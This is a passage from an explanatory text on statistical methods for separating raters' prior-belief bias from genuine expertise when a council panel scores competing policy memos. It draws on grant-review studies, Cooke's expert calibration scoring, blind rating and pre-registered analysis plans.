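Suppose the rater at 80% reads two memos by different advisers, one on each side. If the rater has no other reason to trust either adviser more, the two recommendations cancel out and the rater should stay at 80%. But the rater might first decide that the adviser who agrees is probably good and the other probably poor, and then give the agreeing recommendation more weight. This rater ends up at 87%, having counted the prior twice, once as the starting point and again in judging the advisers. Guess and Coppock's experiments, in which both sides moved towards the evidence, suggest that this mistake is usually too small to push people's beliefs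 further apart.

A council can make the same mistake with its panel. If the economists have already told councillors that they favour the charge, councillors who treat Memo 1's high score as further support are counting the economists' opinion twice. Adjusting the ratings prevents this by letting councillors consider the economists' opinion separately from the quality of the memo.

#### Different standards for acting

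Raters who read the evidence identically can still reach different verdicts because they care about different mistakes. MacCoun gives a simple rule for how sure someone should be before accepting a claim:

required probability = cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

A rater who thinks an unnecessary charge is three times as bad as a missed opportunity needs to be 75% sure before approving Memo 1, while one who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs to be only 50% sure. If both put the probability at 65%, the second rater will approve the memo and the first won't.

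According to MacCoun, this can justify different yes-or-no verdicts but not different readings of how strong the evidence is. An evaluator who asks only "Would you approve this memo?" will mix the verdict with the reading of the evidence, and adjusting the answers may remove a disagreement about values that councillors would want to know about. Asking about the evidence and the recommendation separately would keep them apart.

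### Two readings of the council's ratings

In the running example, the raw means put Memo 1 ahead, and removing the agreement effect puts Memo 2 ahead by a point.

If the four supporters are transport economists and the two opponents are residents who resent paying to drive, the economists' preference for Memo 1 reflects knowledge, and the raw order is the better guide. But if the supporters are cycling campaigners and the opponents have managed a charge in another city, the raw order is misleading, and even the adjusted scores may give Memo 2 too little credit. The ratings are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which case applies.

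MacCoun makes the general point that a difference between two judges can show that something is wrong with at least one of them, but not which one, or whether it is both. Finding out requires comparing their judgments with a correct answer.

The adjusted scores of 6 and 7 estimate what an undecided rater would give. But people can be undecided because they have weighed strong evidence on both sides, or because they have never thought about congestion charges. If the reference point is the second kind of rater, the adjustment replaces the judgment of people who know the subject with the predicted judgment of people who don't.

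### How later results separated bias from expertise

The same problem arises in grant review, since the scientists who understand a proposal best often work in the same area and may want that area to get more money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of expertise "weakly" outweighed the harm from bias.

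*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of the study, analysed 93,558 applications by 36,785 scientists between 1992 and 2005. Li counted an applicant's work as related to a reviewer's if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. But good scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have confused quality with favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. Some had been cited by more permanent members, who serve for four years and have more influence on the committee, and others by more temporary members.

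Li also measured how good each application was, by counting citations to articles the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. Applicants for these large grants had usually finished much of the research already, and published it even if the NIH turned them down. Li didn't use the results of the funded projects because the money itself helps scientists produce more. To check that funding hadn't affected the citation counts, Li compared applications that received the same score but of which only some were funded, because the NIH's institutes have different budgets. The funded ones did no better on this measure on average.

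Researchers can use this measure of quality to tell bias from expertise. A biased reviewer helps related applications whether they are good or not, while a well-informed reviewer helps the good ones and hurts the weak ones. The table illustrates this with invented chances of funding.

| | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from another area | 15% | 25% |
| Related reviewer, informed but unbiased | 10% | 30% |
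| Related reviewer, biased but no better informed | 20% | 30% |
| Related reviewer, informed and biased | 15% | 35% |

Bias raises both columns by the same amount, while expertise widens the gap between them. Without separate columns, an evaluator could see only that related reviewers approve more applications on average.

Li found both effects. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Li attributed about 0.5 of those points to bias, which is what an applicant would gain if quality improved by a quarter of a standard deviation. The committees also responded more to quality when a permanent member knew the area. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants with such a member and by 0.67 points for those without one.

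Li then estimated which applications the NIH would have funded if committees had treated applicants related to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations.

The gain is small, and it depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. If a whole field overvalues the kind of work its reviewers like, some of the bias will look like expertise. Bias may also do harm that these figures leave out. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li points out that scientists who expect unfair treatment may put less effort into their research and applications. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, students from minority groups or rural institutions may also decide not to enter a field that looks closed to them.

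Li had only the committees' decisions, because the NIH destroys the individual scores. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) used 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder of research. Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise by comparing the text of each proposal with the evaluator's own publications. The scores of evaluators who knew the subject were strong predictors of how successful the funded projects were, and other evaluators' scores weren't. However, the experts were accurate mainly when they disliked a proposal. When they gave the best scores, they made large errors and tended to overrate work in their own area. Franzoni and colleagues could follow up only the funded proposals, so they corrected statistically for the others.

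The council can't repeat either study. Researchers can still count the articles a scientist publishes after losing a grant, but a city that rejects a congestion charge never learns what the charge would have done. The remedies below are meant to work without that information.

### Testing raters on questions with known answers

In 1991, Roger Cooke set out the best-known way of testing experts. Experts answer questions in their field that the analyst already knows the answers to. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, and if an expert judges uncertainty well, the true value should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

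Cooke measures how far an expert departs from that pattern with

*D* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four ranges,

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers that actually fell into a range and *p* is the share that should have. The expert's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

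Suppose two of the council's raters each estimate how much traffic fell in ten other cities in the first year of a charge. For the first rater, the truth falls into the four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so *D* is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. For the second, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers lie outside limits that should have contained nine. *D* is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. An expert could get a high calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. The result is the expert's weight, and experts with very low calibration scores get no weight.

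Because the second rater scored poorly, the council could trust their prior less and remove more of its effect. But the test questions have to resemble the question the council faces. The traffic estimates test only whether raters can predict traffic. Whether the city would be better off also depends on how much the loss to low-paid drivers matters, and there are no known answers to that question against which to score raters. A rater might also remember the published figures for famous schemes without being good at predicting the effects of new ones. Questions about lesser-known cities are better, though there may not be ten such cities with reliable data.

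Evaluators' status is a poor substitute for testing how well they predict results. In Franzoni and colleagues' data, evaluators who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores didn't predict results any better than other evaluators' did.

### Letting the agreement effect vary with expertise

With a test score for each rater, the evaluator can estimate whether experts favour their own side more or less than other raters do. The regression becomes

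rating = memo quality − rater severity + (*b* + *hE*) × *A* + error

where *E* is the rater's tested expertise, from 0 to 1. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 1, a matching memo gains two points over an opposing one from a rater who knows nothing about transport, and four points from the best-informed rater. These values are invented.

Experts may favour their side more because they have better reasons to be sure, or because they have built careers on it, so a large *h* is not proof that the agreement effect is knowledge. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, asked undergraduates and psychological scientists to judge hypothetical studies. The scientists' beliefs about the hypotheses influenced their judgments more than the students' beliefs did, but only graduate students and faculty noticed when an experiment's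 results were weak. As at the NIH, the people with more knowledge also showed more effect of their beliefs, so the evaluator can't work out from *h* alone how much of the effect to remove.

To copy Li's test, the council would need memos whose quality it knew in advance. The evaluator could plant an error in some copies of each memo, such as a traffic forecast that doesn't follow from the data. If the economists mark down the flawed copies equally, whether or not they agree with the memo, and other raters miss the error, that is good evidence of expertise. But this only shows that they can spot a bad forecast, and they could still be wrong about whether the city should introduce the charge.

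As with the transport workers in the earlier regression, the evaluator can separate knowledge from position only if there are experts on both sides.

Experts may also be stricter. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analysed 1,450 evaluations of biomedical grant applications and found that reviewers who claimed more expertise tended to score more harshly. An earlier blinded experiment also found that reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues likewise argue that the distance between a proposal and an evaluator's expertise systematically affects the score. An analyst who leaves rater severity out of the regression could therefore mistake experts' strictness for hostility to a recommendation.

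Franzoni and colleagues' results suggest that, if policy experts resemble grant reviewers, an expert's low score for a memo they oppose is more informative than their high score for a memo they support. An evaluator could then adjust those low scores less than the high ones for the expert's prior beliefs, though nobody has shown that the pattern holds for policy advice.

### Removing only part of the effect

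If some of the agreement effect is bias and some is knowledge, the evaluator can remove only the share they take to be bias, *λ* (lambda). The full adjustment lowered Memo 1's mean by 0.67 points and raised Memo 2's by the same amount. A partial adjustment moves each mean in the same direction as the full adjustment, but by *λ* times 0.67 points.

| Share removed (*λ*) | Memo 1 | Memo 2 | Leader |
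|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw) | 6.67 | 6.33 | Memo 1 by 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 6.50 | 6.50 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.33 | 6.67 | Memo 2 by 0.33 |
| 1 (full) | 6.00 | 7.00 | Memo 2 by 1 |

Memo 1 stays ahead only if less than a quarter of the panel's preference for its own side is bias and the rest is knowledge. It is easier for councillors to discuss whether that is plausible than to choose between two rankings.

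A single *λ* treats both camps alike. If the evaluator thinks that the four supporters are experts and the two opponents aren't, the supporters' scores stay at 8 and 5, and the opponents' become 6 and 7. Memo 1 then wins by 7.33 to 5.67, a bigger lead than in the raw scores. If the opponents are the experts, Memo 2 wins by 7.67 to 5.33. An evaluator who can decide which camp counts as expert can produce almost any result, so adjusting the two camps differently requires much stronger evidence than using the same *λ* for both.

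Test results can suggest a value for *λ*. In the earlier calculation, the rater said 80% but should have said 60%, so only 8 of the 25 points were justified. Removing the other 17 makes *λ* about 0.7 and puts Memo 2 ahead by about 0.6 points. This assumes that the raters are as overconfident about the charge as they are about the test questions, and that they use the scale roughly as in the calculation. The council has no later results to check either assumption against.

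### Rating the reasoning apart from the recommendation

Another approach is to ask raters only about qualities that don't depend on which side a memo takes, such as whether the figures are accurate and whether the conclusion follows from them. An economist could then apply their expertise to the traffic model, and their opinion of the charge would matter less.

Separate questions aren't enough if raters already know the recommendation. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people say what they expected a study to find before they read the report. People whose belief the study confirmed found its results more obvious, important and interesting. They also rated its method more highly, so the result affected even their judgment of the method.

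Celniker and Ditto's design avoids this problem by having some people rate the work before they know its results. A council could give a random half of its raters the data and analysis without the recommendation, and the other half the complete memo. If supporters and opponents rate the incomplete version alike but disagree about the complete one, the recommendation is causing the disagreement. The evaluator could then use the first group's scores to compare the reasoning of the two memos without estimating an agreement effect.

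But blind ratings also prevent experts from using some of what they know. An economist who sees that results from 20 other cities contradict a memo's conclusion has good reason to suspect its data, but a blind rater can't see the conclusion. Blind raters would also miss a foolish recommendation that follows a good traffic analysis, and they may guess the recommendation anyway (see the section on reactivity). The council would do best to use blind ratings alongside ratings of the complete memo.

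### Fixing the analysis in advance

Each of these remedies leaves the evaluator with choices, and an evaluator who makes them after seeing the ratings can pick the memo they prefer, even without meaning to. So the evaluator should write the analysis down before anyone scores a memo, and publish or deposit it somewhere that records the date. The plan should cover

- the exact question about priors, and how the evaluator turns the answers into *A*
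- the statistical model, including how it treats severity and missing priors
- the test of expertise, if there is one, and the score at which a rater counts as an expert
- the values of *λ* that the evaluator will report
- the size of lead below which the evaluator will call the result a tie.

The evaluator should set the rule for who counts as an expert before learning which side the experts are on. Otherwise the evaluator can easily count a doctorate in economics as expertise when economists favour the charge, and experience of running a bus company when they don't.

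The report should then give the raw, partly adjusted and fully adjusted results together, with their ranges of uncertainty. In the running example, Memo 1 leads in the raw scores and Memo 2 leads in the other two. If the same memo led in all three, councillors could rely on the ranking without deciding how much the raters knew. Here the ranking depends on that judgment, and the evaluator should say so instead of naming a winner.

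This is the only remedy always available for policy advice, because it requires no known answers or later results. It stops evaluators from choosing a convenient analysis, but the councillors still have to judge how much the panel knows. The reasons raters gave with their priors can help, because councillors can check, for example, a rater's claim to have managed a bus depot.
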